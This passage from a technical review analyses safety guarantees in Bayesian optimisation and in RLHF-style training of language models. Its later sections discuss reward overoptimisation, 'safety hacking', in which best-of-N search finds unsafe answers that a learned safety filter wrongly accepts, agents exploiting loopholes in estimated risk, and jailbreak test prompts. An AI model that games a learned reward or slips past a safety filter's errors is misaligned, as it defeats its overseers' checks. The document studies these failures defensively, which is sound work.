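Fiedler and colleagues found that every implementation of SafeOpt they knew of replaced the theoretical multiplier with a heuristic, typically a constant of 2, 3 or 4. The bounds available at the time were often so cautious that the algorithm could not explore at all. A fixed multiplier makes SafeOpt usable, but the proof of safety no longer applies.

An experiment tested whether this matters by running SafeOpt 10,000 times on one artificial function with a norm of 10. The runs that used the formula had δ set to 1%, which allows about 100 unsafe runs.

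| Multiplier | Runs with an unsafe experiment |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 2 | 2,862 |
| Formula with the true norm | 0 |
| Formula with a norm of 2.5 | 1,338 |

The exact rates apply only to this function. In a separate test with 100 functions, a bound with a multiplier of 2 failed at one or more inputs in 27% of datasets on average, though the rate varied greatly between functions.

The last row of the table is the most worrying, because an engineer who follows the theory can easily make that mistake. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known mathematical descriptions of the RKHS norm and found no way to turn realistic engineering knowledge into a number for B. A very large guess doesn't solve the problem, because nobody can say how large would be large enough, and it widens the bounds until the algorithm cannot move beyond its starting designs.

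Their remedy, Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO), takes the Gaussian process out of the safety check. If the measured value at x is y and the noise never exceeds E, a new design x′ is safe whenever

y + E + L · d(x, x′) ≤ 0.

The true value at x is at most y + E, and moving to x′ can add at most L times the distance. This guarantee has no failure probability. The Gaussian process is now used only to choose where to measure next, so a bad fit can waste experiments but can't make them unsafe. LoSBO also performed better than the version of SafeOpt with valid bounds on several classes of function, although there is no proof that it explores well.

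LoSBO still needs a maximum slope L and a maximum measurement error E, but an engineer can at least relate these to the machine. Both must be known in advance, because estimating the slope takes measurements that must themselves be safe. Normally distributed noise has no maximum, so strictly speaking it violates the assumption of a maximum error.

Newer methods have the same problem. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026), a robot tries new behaviour until its cost so far plus a pessimistic forecast of its future cost reaches a budget, then switches to a policy already known to be safe. The paper's safety theorem assumes known Lipschitz constants and a known bound on the RKHS norm of the robot's dynamics.

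### Controlling the rate of violations

An algorithm can drop these assumptions if it may sometimes fail. Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, propose Safe-BOCP, which limits the share of unsafe trials over the whole search:

(number of unsafe trials among the first T) / T ≤ α.

Online conformal prediction can limit the share of trials that violate the constraint by adjusting the caution after every trial. For example, suppose the target violation rate is 10% and the multiplier that sets the caution starts at 2. Each violation raises the multiplier by 0.45 and each safe trial lowers it by 0.05, so nine safe trials cancel one violation. Once the multiplier reaches 10, the system uses only designs it already knows to be safe, so the multiplier can never exceed 10.45. After T trials with V violations it equals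 2 + 0.5V − 0.05T, so V can be at most 0.1T + 16.9. That is at most 11.7% of 1,000 trials and 10.02% of 100,000, whatever the true constraint looks like.

Zhang and colleagues prove that their algorithm keeps the rate at or below α when the safety feedback is exact. When the feedback is noisy, the algorithm is more conservative and keeps the rate below α with probability at least 1 − δ.

SafeOpt is designed to avoid all violations but depends on B, while Safe-BOCP needs no such constant but allows some unsafe trials. Which is better depends on how harmful a violation would be. A laboratory that screens molecules can tolerate an occasional failed batch, but a surgeon can't use a method that allows one unsafe setting in ten. Limiting the rate of violations also doesn't protect any particular trial, since the violations could all occur early or at the designs with the best scores. Safe-BOCP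 also requires checking after each trial whether the true constraint held, which rules out harms that appear only years later.

### Covering the input space

In *Domain-Agnostic Scalable AI Safety Ensuring Framework*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) use a Lipschitz assumption in another way. A classifier labels each of an AI system's possible actions as safe or unsafe. They measure how often the classifier is wrong on labelled test data, then use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that an action labelled safe is unsafe. The system may take the action only if this probability is below a threshold. Otherwise, it falls back on a default such as braking.

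Kim and colleagues train and test the classifier on the same labelled data, which would normally make the measured error rate too low. They compensate with a condition on the data and a pessimistic way of counting.

The condition is that the data cover the input space. Each of the N data points is the centre of a ball of radius ζ. The dataset is "ζ-informative" if every set of k balls, for every k, contains at least a share k/N of the input distribution. A dataset that meets this condition with a small ζ represents the distribution closely. If ten of 1,000 points lie almost on top of one another, their balls nearly coincide but must still contain 1% of the distribution, so ζ has to be larger.

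The classifier is assumed to be Lipschitz, so inputs within ζ of a test point have raw outputs within some distance ξ of that point's output. The pessimistic count treats a test point as correctly classified only if every output within ξ of its own would give the right label. Suppose k of N unsafe test points pass this check. The balls of radius ζ around them contain at least k/N of all unsafe inputs, and the classifier labels everything in those balls as unsafe, so it misses at most 1 − k/N of unsafe inputs. The argument works for every classifier with the assumed Lipschitz constant, including one trained on these test points.

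In an invented example, a tenth of actions are unsafe, and there are 1,000 unsafe and 1,000 safe test points. The classifier wrongly passes two of the unsafe points and catches eight others only narrowly. It passes 950 of the safe points, 900 of them clearly. The ordinary estimate is that 0.02% of the actions it passes are unsafe:

(0.1 × 0.002) / (0.1 × 0.002 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 0.0002.

The pessimistic count treats all ten doubtful unsafe points as missed and only the 900 clear safe points as passed. If neither of the two missed points was passed clearly, the bound is (0.1 × 0.01)/(0.9 × 0.9), or about 0.12%. A system with a threshold of 0.1% would have to use its default action.

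The calculation depends on the user's figure for the share of actions that are unsafe. If the true share were a fifth instead of a tenth, the bound would more than double. The user also can't compute ζ from the sample alone, because it depends on the distribution the sample is supposed to represent.

The bound also applies to a typical action that the classifier passes, not the highest-scoring one. If a system picks the highest-scoring action that passes, and unsafe actions tend to score well, the risk can exceed the bound, as it did for accepted reactor designs.

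Kim and colleagues prove a scaling law for the amount of data. To keep both kinds of classifier error below α, the expected number of labelled points required satisfies

N ≤ A · α^(−2n),

where A is a constant and n is the dimension of the input. Halving α multiplies the right-hand side by 2²ⁿ. For n = 2 this is a factor of 16. For n = 20 it is about 1.1 trillion. The law is an upper limit, so real problems may need far less, especially if the inputs occupy only a small part of the space. But covering a space with many dimensions is hard for any method. Ten million points arranged in a grid give 3,162 values along each axis in two dimensions and just over two values along each axis in twenty.

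Their main experiment used a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without entering hazardous areas. They collected five million safe and five million unsafe labelled examples from the simulator. The robot then had 3 collisions in 10 million actions, compared with between 1,000 and 3,000 at the same level of performance for PPO-Lag, a standard method that penalises collisions during training. Versions without the pessimistic counting and the special training method did worse than the full framework.

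This is a very large improvement, and as a measurement it doesn't depend on the theorem's assumptions. It does depend on a simulator that can produce five million unsafe examples at no cost, and the test took place in that same simulator. The experiment also put little pressure on the classifier's errors, since all passed actions had the same objective value and the system chose among them at random. (The policy that proposed the actions had been trained for reward, so some pressure remained.)

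In a smaller test, a language model wrote 16 answers to each prompt and the classifier removed those it classified as harmful. The labels came from the cost model of Dai and colleagues, not from people. The measured violation rates stayed below the chosen thresholds, but they measure disagreement with another learned model.

### The scenario approach

The scenario approach gives a guarantee for the optimised solution itself and needs neither a Lipschitz constant nor a norm. Calafiore and Campi described it for control engineering in 2006, and Campi and Garatti later extended it. The approach applies when the constraint depends on a random quantity, such as the weather, and the engineer can evaluate the constraint for any design once that quantity is known. The engineer draws m independent scenarios and finds the best design that satisfies the constraint in all of them.

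Suppose a town wants the smallest water tank that meets daily demand. Given demand figures for m independent days, it would choose a tank that holds the largest demand recorded. More than 1% of future days can exceed that size only if none of the m days was in the top 1% for demand. With 299 days, the chance of this is less than 5%, as in the zero-failure test. The guarantee holds even though the tank is sized to exactly meet demand on the worst recorded day.

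With d decision variables, the solution of a convex problem depends on at most d of the scenarios. Removing any of the others would leave it unchanged, so the others act much like fresh tests. Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2025), in *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*, state the general result. The probability that the solution's true risk exceeds ν is at most κ if

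Σ C(m, s) · νˢ · (1 − ν)ᵐ⁻ˢ ≤ κ, summed from s = 0 to d − 1,

where C(m, s) is the number of ways to choose s scenarios out of m. The left-hand side is the probability of fewer than d violations in m trials that each fail with probability ν. The table shows how many scenarios this requires for a risk of 1% with 95% confidence.

| Decision variables | Scenarios needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 299 |
| 2 | 473 |
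| 5 | 913 |
| 10 | 1,568 |
| 100 | about 11,700 |

These are the same numbers as for a Clopper–Pearson test that allows d − 1 violations. The zero-failure test of a finished design needs only 299 trials, however many variables there are, but the design may fail. The scenario approach needs more data for complex designs but guarantees the result without a separate test.

When a constraint is learned, the labelled data points can't serve as scenarios, because a scenario is a complete constraint and each data point gives the constraint's value at only one input. An engineer could instead treat each fitted model in an ensemble as a scenario, since a model is a complete constraint. The guarantee would then cover the true constraint if the true constraint were one more independent draw from the process that produced the models. Bootstrapped models don't meet this condition, because they can all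 share an error, as the motor's lines did. Neural networks and decision trees also generally make the problem non-convex, so this formula no longer applies.

Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, accept such a condition in order to estimate the norm that SafeOpt needs. At each step they generate 1,000 random functions that agree with the measurements so far, rank them by norm, and use one of the largest norms as B. For a 90% chance that B is large enough, with 99% confidence, they can discard more than 70 of the largest norms before choosing B. An earlier algorithm, *PACSBO* (2024), also estimates the norm from data.

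In 200 trials with artificial functions, B was too small only twice. In another test, on a function with a norm of 5, SafeOpt made unsafe choices when given a norm of 1 and failed to find the optimum in the available time when given a norm of 25. The new method made no unsafe choices and found the optimum. It also tuned the controller of a real pendulum in 30 experiments without a failure.

The proof assumes that the true function's norm comes from the same distribution as the norms of the random functions. The researchers acknowledge that this is a prior belief about the unknown function. The 200 trials were a favourable test of this assumption because the researchers built the true functions from random combinations of kernels, much as the algorithm builds its random functions. Still, a belief that adapts to the data seems better than guessing once before the first measurement.

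### Bounds over plausible hypotheses

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) replaces the smoothness assumption with a list of theories about how the world works. Each theory predicts the observations and gives a probability of harm for every possible action. The list can be infinite but must be countable, and it must contain the true theory with a prior probability above zero. A guardrail blocks an action if any sufficiently plausible theory gives that action too high a probability of harm.

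The main result relies on a fact about Bayesian updating. If the true theory generates the data, then with probability at least 1 − δ its posterior probability never falls below δ times its prior. This holds because 1 divided by the true theory's posterior doesn't rise on average as data arrive, so it has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever growing twentyfold.

A theory is "sufficiently plausible", and goes on the shortlist, if its posterior probability is at least a fraction α of the total for itself and all theories ranked above it by posterior. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory stays on the shortlist at all times. When it does, the bound, which is the highest probability of harm under any shortlisted theory, is at least as high as the true probability for every action at every step. An agent that searches through millions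 of actions then can't find one whose risk the bound understates.

For example, let δ be 5% and the true theory's prior 1%, so α must be just under 0.05%. Four theories remain:

| Posterior probability | Probability of harm |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1% |
| 9% | 0.2% |
| 0.96% | 20% |
| 0.04% | 90% |

The average probability of harm, weighted by the posteriors, is about 0.3%. The shortlist contains the first three theories, so the bound is 20%. The bound is higher than the average because it allows for a theory with less than a 1% chance of being true.

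Bengio and colleagues prove a tighter result for independent observations from one distribution. They multiply each theory's posterior probability by the probability of harm it predicts. After enough data, the theory with the highest product predicts a probability of harm at least as high as the true one. The theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough, so nobody can tell when the bound starts to hold. The independence assumption also fails for an agent whose behaviour changes as it learns.

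One test of the guardrails used an artificial game with ten actions, in which a reward above a certain level causes an explosion. There were 1,024 equally likely theories, so a guarantee with 95% probability requires α to be below 0.00005. With α close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, which prevented deaths but also rewards. With intermediate values, it did about as well as a guardrail based on the average probability of harm, sometimes better and sometimes worse. But the useful values were all above 1/1,024, where the theorem guarantees nothing in this game.

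The risk allowed for each action also accumulates over time. With a limit of 10% per action, an agent that always acts at the limit has a 93% chance of an explosion within 25 steps, even if every estimate is exact.

Outside a small game, nobody knows the prior probability of the true theory. If the true theory takes 100 bits to describe and each bit halves its prior, that prior is about 10⁻³⁰, and the shortlist would have to include almost any theory that predicts disaster. The true theory may also be missing from the list.

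The theorem requires exact posteriors, which take too much computation for realistic theories. Bengio and colleagues expect to estimate them with neural networks. One open problem they list is how to stop the agent from learning to exploit loopholes in the estimated risk. The estimate would itself be a learned constraint, and the proof doesn't cover its errors.

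## What happens when language models are optimised against learned safety models?

Training a language model against a learned cost model usually lowers the predicted costs, but there is much less evidence about how often the trained model's answers do harm. Searching through many candidate answers can make safety worse or better. In tests by Wachi and colleagues, choosing the highest-scoring of 256 filtered answers raised the share of unsafe answers from 9.1% to 13.4% with one reward model but lowered it to 6.8% with another.

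### Safe RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually fits one reward model to people's rankings of answers, then trains the language model to score highly on it. Safe RLHF, introduced in the first section, uses a reward model r for helpfulness and a separate cost model C. It looks for the language model with the highest average reward whose average cost is at most d. To do this, it maximises

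E[ r(x, y) − λ · ( C(x, y) − d ) ],

where λ is the price of harm. If the average cost exceeds d, training raises λ, and if the average cost is below d, λ falls. The usual Kullback–Leibler penalty also applies.

At λ = 0.5, training favours an answer that is one point more helpful if it adds less than two points of cost. Because λ is the same for every prompt, training allows harm where it gains the most helpfulness. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* adds that the theory behind this method guarantees that cost stays within the limit only on average over the training iterations. The final language model can therefore exceed the limit.

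### HC-RLHF

High-Confidence Safe RLHF (HC-RLHF), the method of Chittepu and colleagues, adds a held-out safety test like that of the Seldonian algorithms. To make the trained model likely to pass, it uses a stricter constraint during training:

mean(C) + K(δ) · sd(C) ≤ τ, with K(δ) = 4t/√B + 2t/√m.

Here τ is the cost limit, B is the number of answers in a training batch and m is the number of answers in the safety test. Each t comes from Student's distribution at confidence 1 − δ. The researchers chose the factors 4 and 2 by experiment. The safety test after training requires only that mean(C) + t · sd(C)/√m be at most τ.

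Suppose B = 64, m = 4,000 and δ = 10%. Then K is about 0.69, so training has to bring the average cost 0.69 standard deviations below the limit. The safety test requires only 0.02 standard deviations, so the model can do much worse on new prompts than in training and still pass.

Penalising the standard deviation has an odd side effect. From the training reward that Chittepu and colleagues derive, one extra point of cost lowers an answer's reward by

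λ · ( 1 + K · (C − mean(C)) / sd(C) ).

This is largest for answers with very high costs, as it should be. But with K = 0.69, it is negative for answers more than 1.45 standard deviations below the average cost. Making such an answer even more harmless increases the spread of costs, which lowers the answer's reward.

The experiments used Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2-3B, which have 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. To test the guarantee, the researchers ran the method 30 times on the smallest model with δ = 10%, and none of the returned models exceeded the limit. A method that failed 10% of the time would have only a 4% chance of no failures in 30 independent trials. However, the trials resampled the same data, so they were not fully independent. Every candidate also passed the safety test, so the trials don't show whether the test would catch an unsafe model.

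In another experiment, they trained Llama 3.2-3B once with each method at each of five cost limits. HC-RLHF met all five limits, while Safe RLHF exceeded the two strictest. They also used GPT-4 to compare the two methods' answers to 100 prompts. It rated HC-RLHF's answer more harmless 46 times and Safe RLHF's 29 times, with 25 ties. If the methods were equally harmless, a split at least this uneven would occur about 6% of the time. HC-RLHF's lead on helpfulness was clearer, at 55 to 30.

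### From learned cost to actual harm

HC-RLHF's theorem limits only the average learned cost, not the share of answers that people would judge harmful, so a model can pass the test while many of its answers score above the limit. If costs are normally distributed and their average is 0.69 standard deviations below the limit, 25% of answers exceed it. If the model only just passes the test in the example above, 49% do.

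The limit is also hard to interpret because, as Liu and colleagues explain, comparisons between answers determine only the differences between their scores. Dai and colleagues used safety labels to place zero between harmless and harmful answers, but HC-RLHF fits its cost model to comparisons alone. Adding 5 to every score would leave that fit unchanged but could make a model fail the safety test. The added amount could also differ between prompts, since people compare only answers to the same prompt. A neural network will probably use similar scales for similar prompts, but the comparisons don't require this.

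To link the learned cost to harm, people would have to label the trained model's answers to new prompts. The developer could then use

Pr(harmful) ≤ Pr(C > 0) + Pr(C ≤ 0) · Pr(harmful | C ≤ 0).

If the cost model scores 4% of answers above zero and people judge 3% of the rest harmful, at most 6.9% of all answers are harmful. Measuring the first probability needs no human labels, so the labelling can focus on answers that the cost model accepts (those scoring zero or below). Those answers must come from the trained model, because optimisation may have made accepted harmful answers more common. A guarantee would need an upper confidence bound on each probability.

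*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect evidence on this link. Its method, LARA, leaves the language model unchanged. LARA first runs a binary search on a small set of prompts to find the weight λ at which the expected cost just meets the limit. It then draws N answers and returns the one with the highest r − λC, where r is the reward and C is the cost. The search assumes a smooth reweighting of the model's answers, which best-of-N sampling only approximates. With N = 1, λ has no effect. In the experiments, though, the calibrated λ was close to the smallest value that met the limit.

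For Llama 3.2-3B this value was 0.6. A separate cost model scored answers chosen with λ = 0 as much more harmful than those chosen with λ = 0.6. But GPT-4o-mini's harmlessness ratings of the same answers hardly changed between λ = 0, 0.6 and 2. The researchers attribute this to GPT-4o-mini, whose helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the separate reward and cost models. GPT-4o-mini may well have been rating overall quality. But its ratings would also stay flat if lowering the learned cost did little to reduce harm, and without human labels there is no way to tell which explanation is right.

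### Objections to the cost model

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* argues that cost models fitted to comparisons misjudge harmless answers. When people compare two harmless answers, the cost model has to give one of them a higher cost. Five answers to a prompt produce ten comparisons but only five safety labels, so the comparisons can outweigh the labels. The researchers construct a five-answer example in which this pushes a harmless answer's cost above zero.

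However, the comparisons and labels don't have to conflict. Costs of −50, −40, −30, −20 and −10 would rank five harmless answers and still keep them all well below zero. They conflict only if something prevents the scores from moving that far, such as short training or a model that can't score the answers independently. Real cost models have such limits, so the problem may still occur.

The researchers show an example of the sensitivity to alarming words mentioned in the first section. Safe RLHF's cost model classed a reply as unsafe even though the reply refused to help with social engineering, which it called dangerous and unethical. Their method, CS-RLHF, replaces the cost model with a classifier fitted to 2,500 labelled prompt–answer pairs, whose score runs from 0 (safe) to 1 (unsafe).

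To compare the two cost models, the researchers had both language models answer 1,000 prompts. Human experts then checked the answers that each cost model classed as safe.

| Answers from | Cost model | Classed as safe | Unsafe according to experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Safe RLHF | 94 | 8 (8.5%) |
| Safe RLHF | CS-RLHF | 786 | 72 (9.2%) |
| CS-RLHF | Safe RLHF | 230 | 13 (5.7%) |
| CS-RLHF | CS-RLHF | 898 | 56 (6.2%) |

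The new cost model is much more useful because it accepts far more harmless answers, but the answers it accepts are no safer. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* claims that the new method is about eight times as efficient at identifying unsafe responses, but the figures it cites count answers classed as safe (786 against 94).

On XSTest, a set of 450 prompts that includes harmless ones with alarming words, the new cost model scored 0.91 and 0.96 on the two sets of answers, close to the human scores of 0.89 and 0.92. Safe RLHF's cost model scored 0.07 and 0.32. These low scores fit the complaint about alarming words, but a cost model whose threshold was far too strict would also score badly.

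CS-RLHF also replaces the changing price of harm with a fixed penalty. It maximises

E[r] − λ · max( E[C] − d, 0 ).

If λ is large enough, the penalty for exceeding the limit by more than ε outweighs any possible gain in reward. When every reward lies between −R and R, moving from the worst answer to the best gains 2R, so λ must be at least 2R/ε, twice the bound given in the theorem. For example, suppose a harmless answer has reward −R and cost d, and a harmful one has reward R and cost d + 1.5ε. With λ = R/ε, the penalty for the harmful answer is 1.5R, which is less than the gain of 2R, so training favours the harmful answer and exceeds the limit by 1.5ε. In practice the researchers choose a moderate λ by experiment. The limit still applies to the average learned cost.

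A cost between 0 and 1 reduces the problem of safety compensation, because no answer can have a negative cost that offsets the harm of another. If the average cost is at most 0.05, at most 10% of answers can have a cost above 0.5. If the costs are also accurate probabilities of harm for the trained model's answers, the average cost is the expected share of harmful answers. HC-RLHF's safety test would be much more informative with such a cost model.

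On 120 jailbreak prompts, written to get around a model's safety training, CS-RLHF gave 14 unsafe answers and Safe RLHF gave 98. But these counts appear to come from CS-RLHF's own cost model, which its language model was trained to satisfy. Human comparisons are better evidence and show a smaller difference. On 1,172 prompts, including jailbreaks, people judged CS-RLHF's answer more harmless 677 times and Safe RLHF's 455 times, with 40 ties.

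### Filter, then rank

Many systems draw several answers and use a safety model to filter them, without retraining the language model. Wachi and colleagues analyse the simplest version, constrained best-of-N:

1. Draw N independent answers to the prompt.
2. Discard every answer whose safety score is below a threshold b.
3. Return the remaining answer with the highest learned reward, or abstain if none remains.

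They call it safety hacking when the returned answer has passed the filter but is unsafe. This can happen only if the filter wrongly accepts some unsafe answers. The true safety score of an unsafe answer is 0, so accepting one means a squared error of at least b². The share of accepted answers that are unsafe is therefore at most

(mean squared error) / (b² · share of answers accepted).

With a root-mean-square error of 0.1 and b = 0.95, this is 1.4% if the filter accepts 80% of answers and 11% if it accepts only 10%.

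The ranking then determines how often an unsafe accepted answer wins. Pick any reward score t. Let a be the chance that a single draw is safe, accepted and above t, and let u be the same chance for an unsafe draw. The condition described earlier, that an unsafe accepted answer scores above t and no safe one does, then gives

Pr(unsafe answer returned) ≥ (1 − a)ᴺ − (1 − a − u)ᴺ.

With a = 0.1%, u = 1% and N = 300, the probability is at least 70%. Swapping the values of a and u makes it at most 30%, by the same argument with safe and unsafe exchanged.

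The earlier result about wider error tails is a special case of a theorem by Wachi and colleagues. The probability of returning an unsafe answer approaches 100% if t can rise with N so that the expected number of safe accepted answers above t shrinks to zero while the expected number of unsafe ones grows without limit. If this holds for a fifth of prompts, the overall rate of unsafe answers eventually reaches at least 20%. In one of the earlier cases with small average errors, the language model gives an unsafe answer once in 10,000 draws, and that answer passes the filter and gets the highest reward. With b = 0.95, the safety model's root-mean-square error is below 0.01, but a search over 30,000 draws returns the unsafe answer 95% of the time.

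Their remedy is the softer rule described earlier, constrained pessimistic sampling (cPes). After clipping the rewards, it subtracts a common level set by a penalty strength, changes negative results to zero, and picks an answer at random in proportion to what is left. Suppose the accepted answers have rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3. With a penalty strength of 1, the level is 2/3, and the chances of selection are 0%, 8%, 33% and 58%. With a strength of 10, the chances are 21%, 24%, 26% and 29%. Constrained best-of-N would always return the answer with reward 3.

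In the simulation described earlier, constrained best-of-N almost always returned an unsafe answer with 8,192 draws. With the same number of draws, cPes returned unsafe answers 1.5% of the time at a penalty strength of 1, 4.2% at 0.1 and 15.2% at 0.02. When the researchers made the reward errors equally large for safe and unsafe answers, constrained best-of-N's rate of unsafe answers fell to zero by 32 draws.

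### Measurements on language models

Wachi and colleagues also tested the procedure on 714 harmful prompts from public benchmarks. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct generated 256 answers to each, and the safety model Llama Guard 3 filtered them. The reward model came from Dai and colleagues' project. The HarmBench classifier, another learned model, labelled answers as safe or unsafe, so these results measure disagreement between two learned safety models. The researchers repeated the test with another reward model, Skywork, and with another filter, ShieldGemma.

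The table shows the share of returned answers that were unsafe. The last two columns split the 256-draw result into prompts where no safe answer passed the filter and prompts where an unsafe answer outscored a safe one. Small differences in the totals come from rounding.

| Filter and reward model | 1 draw | 256 draws | No safe answer passed | Unsafe answer outscored a safe one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
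| Llama Guard, Dai and colleagues' | 9.1% | 13.4% | 1.6% | 11.7% |
| Llama Guard, Skywork | 9.1% | 6.8% | 1.6% | 5.3% |
| ShieldGemma, Dai and colleagues' | 12.1% | 14.8% | 1.0% | 13.8% |

Drawing more answers makes it more likely that at least one safe answer passes the filter, so the increases in the first and last rows came from the ranking. The first two rows used the same answers and the same filter, so the difference between 13.4% and 6.8% comes entirely from the reward model. One likely reason is that Dai and colleagues trained their reward model on helpfulness rankings alone. Separating helpfulness from harmlessness gives the developer more control, but it can leave the filter as the only protection against answers that are helpful but harmful.

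The increase is far below the worst case, in which the system would choose an unsafe answer whenever one passed the filter. However, these percentages exclude abstentions. With ShieldGemma, the system abstained 14% of the time with one draw but only 1% with 256. If abstentions count as safe, the unsafe share rises from about 10.4% to 14.6%, a larger increase than the table shows.

With Dai and colleagues' reward model, the learned reward kept rising as N grew, but GPT-5-mini's ratings of the answers fell. GPT-5-mini had been instructed to give unsafe or useless answers a score of zero. cPes limited both changes. But with Skywork, cPes returned unsafe answers 8.7% of the time, more often than constrained best-of-N did. Skywork tended to rank safe answers highest, so cPes gave less safe results by following the ranking less closely. Wachi and colleagues claim only that the risk of cPes has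 a limit that doesn't depend on N, not that cPes is always safer.

The theory and the tests cover independent draws. A system that revises its answers in response to the safety and reward scores might find more of the filter's errors, but the experiments didn't test this.

### Ensembles and pessimism

Another way to allow for errors is to fit several reward models and lower an answer's score when they disagree. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) reviews the history of this idea, which comes from research on reward overoptimisation. Gao and colleagues (2022) used a stronger "gold" reward model in place of human judgement and found that its scores diverged from the learned reward as training went on. Coste and colleagues (2023) combined several reward models by taking their average score, their lowest score, or the average minus a multiple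 of the variance. The last two reduced overoptimisation. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) also found that ensembles helped, but warned that their members can share errors, and found that the lowest score can work less well than the average when the ensemble is small or its members are highly correlated.

Hahami and colleagues show that all three rules are special cases or approximations of one formula:

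r̃ = −β · ln( average of exp(−rᵢ/β) ),

where rᵢ is the score from model i. The formula gives the worst average reward that an adversary could achieve by changing the weights of the models, if the adversary pays β for each unit of Kullback–Leibler divergence from equal weights. As β grows, r̃ approaches the average score, and as β shrinks, it approaches the lowest. If the scores are normally distributed, r̃ is the average minus the variance divided by 2β.

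Suppose eight of ten models score an answer at 2 and the other two score it at −1, for an average of 1.4. With β = 1, the formula gives 0.43 and the normal approximation gives 0.6. With β = 0.2, the formula gives −0.68, but the approximation gives −2.6, which is lower than any model's score. Variance is also hard to estimate from a few models; with five, the typical error is about 71% of the true variance. For a cost model the signs are reversed, so the cautious score is β · ln( average of exp(Cᵢ/β) ), which is never below the average cost.

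Huang and colleagues (2025) studied pessimism for best-of-N sampling. Their work concerns coverage, or how well the original model's answers represent those that the optimised system returns. According to Wachi and colleagues, who built cPes on this work, such pessimism can prevent a larger N from making the true reward worse under suitable conditions. However, pessimism can't identify which unsafe answers a filter has wrongly accepted.

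Like the bootstrapped lines in the motor example, reward models can share an error, and their disagreement then gives no warning of it. Write each model's score as

rᵢ = true value + shared error + own error.

Averaging many models removes their individual errors but leaves the error they share. Disagreement between models reflects only their individual errors, so penalising it doesn't remove the shared error either. If five models all give a bad answer a score of 3, the variance is zero and the answer receives no penalty. Optimisation will then favour that answer over a good one with an average score of 2.

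For example, suppose each model's error has a standard deviation of 1 and the errors of any two models have a correlation of 0.8. Averaging infinitely many such models reduces the error's standard deviation only to 0.89. The expected variance between models is 0.2, although each model's error variance is 1. High correlations are plausible because reward models often learn from the same comparisons and start from the same language model. If the people who made the comparisons tended to prefer long answers, every model can learn to overrate length.

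These studies of overoptimisation are about reward, so they don't show how often an optimised system breaks a safety constraint, but a reward ensemble can affect that rate. Suppose Wachi and colleagues' simulation used the average of 25 reward models instead of one. If the models' errors were independent, the standard deviation would fall from 1.0 to 0.2 for unsafe answers and from 0.2 to 0.04 for safe ones. With 8,192 draws, the system would return an unsafe answer about 1% of the time. If the models shared all their errors, the rate would stay at 99.96%.

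An ensemble changes the filter instead, by requiring several safety models to accept each answer. If three models each wrongly accept 10% of unsafe answers, only 0.1% get past all three when their errors are independent, but 10% do when their errors are identical. Agreement between the models doesn't show which is the case, but people can find out by labelling a sample of the answers that all three accept.
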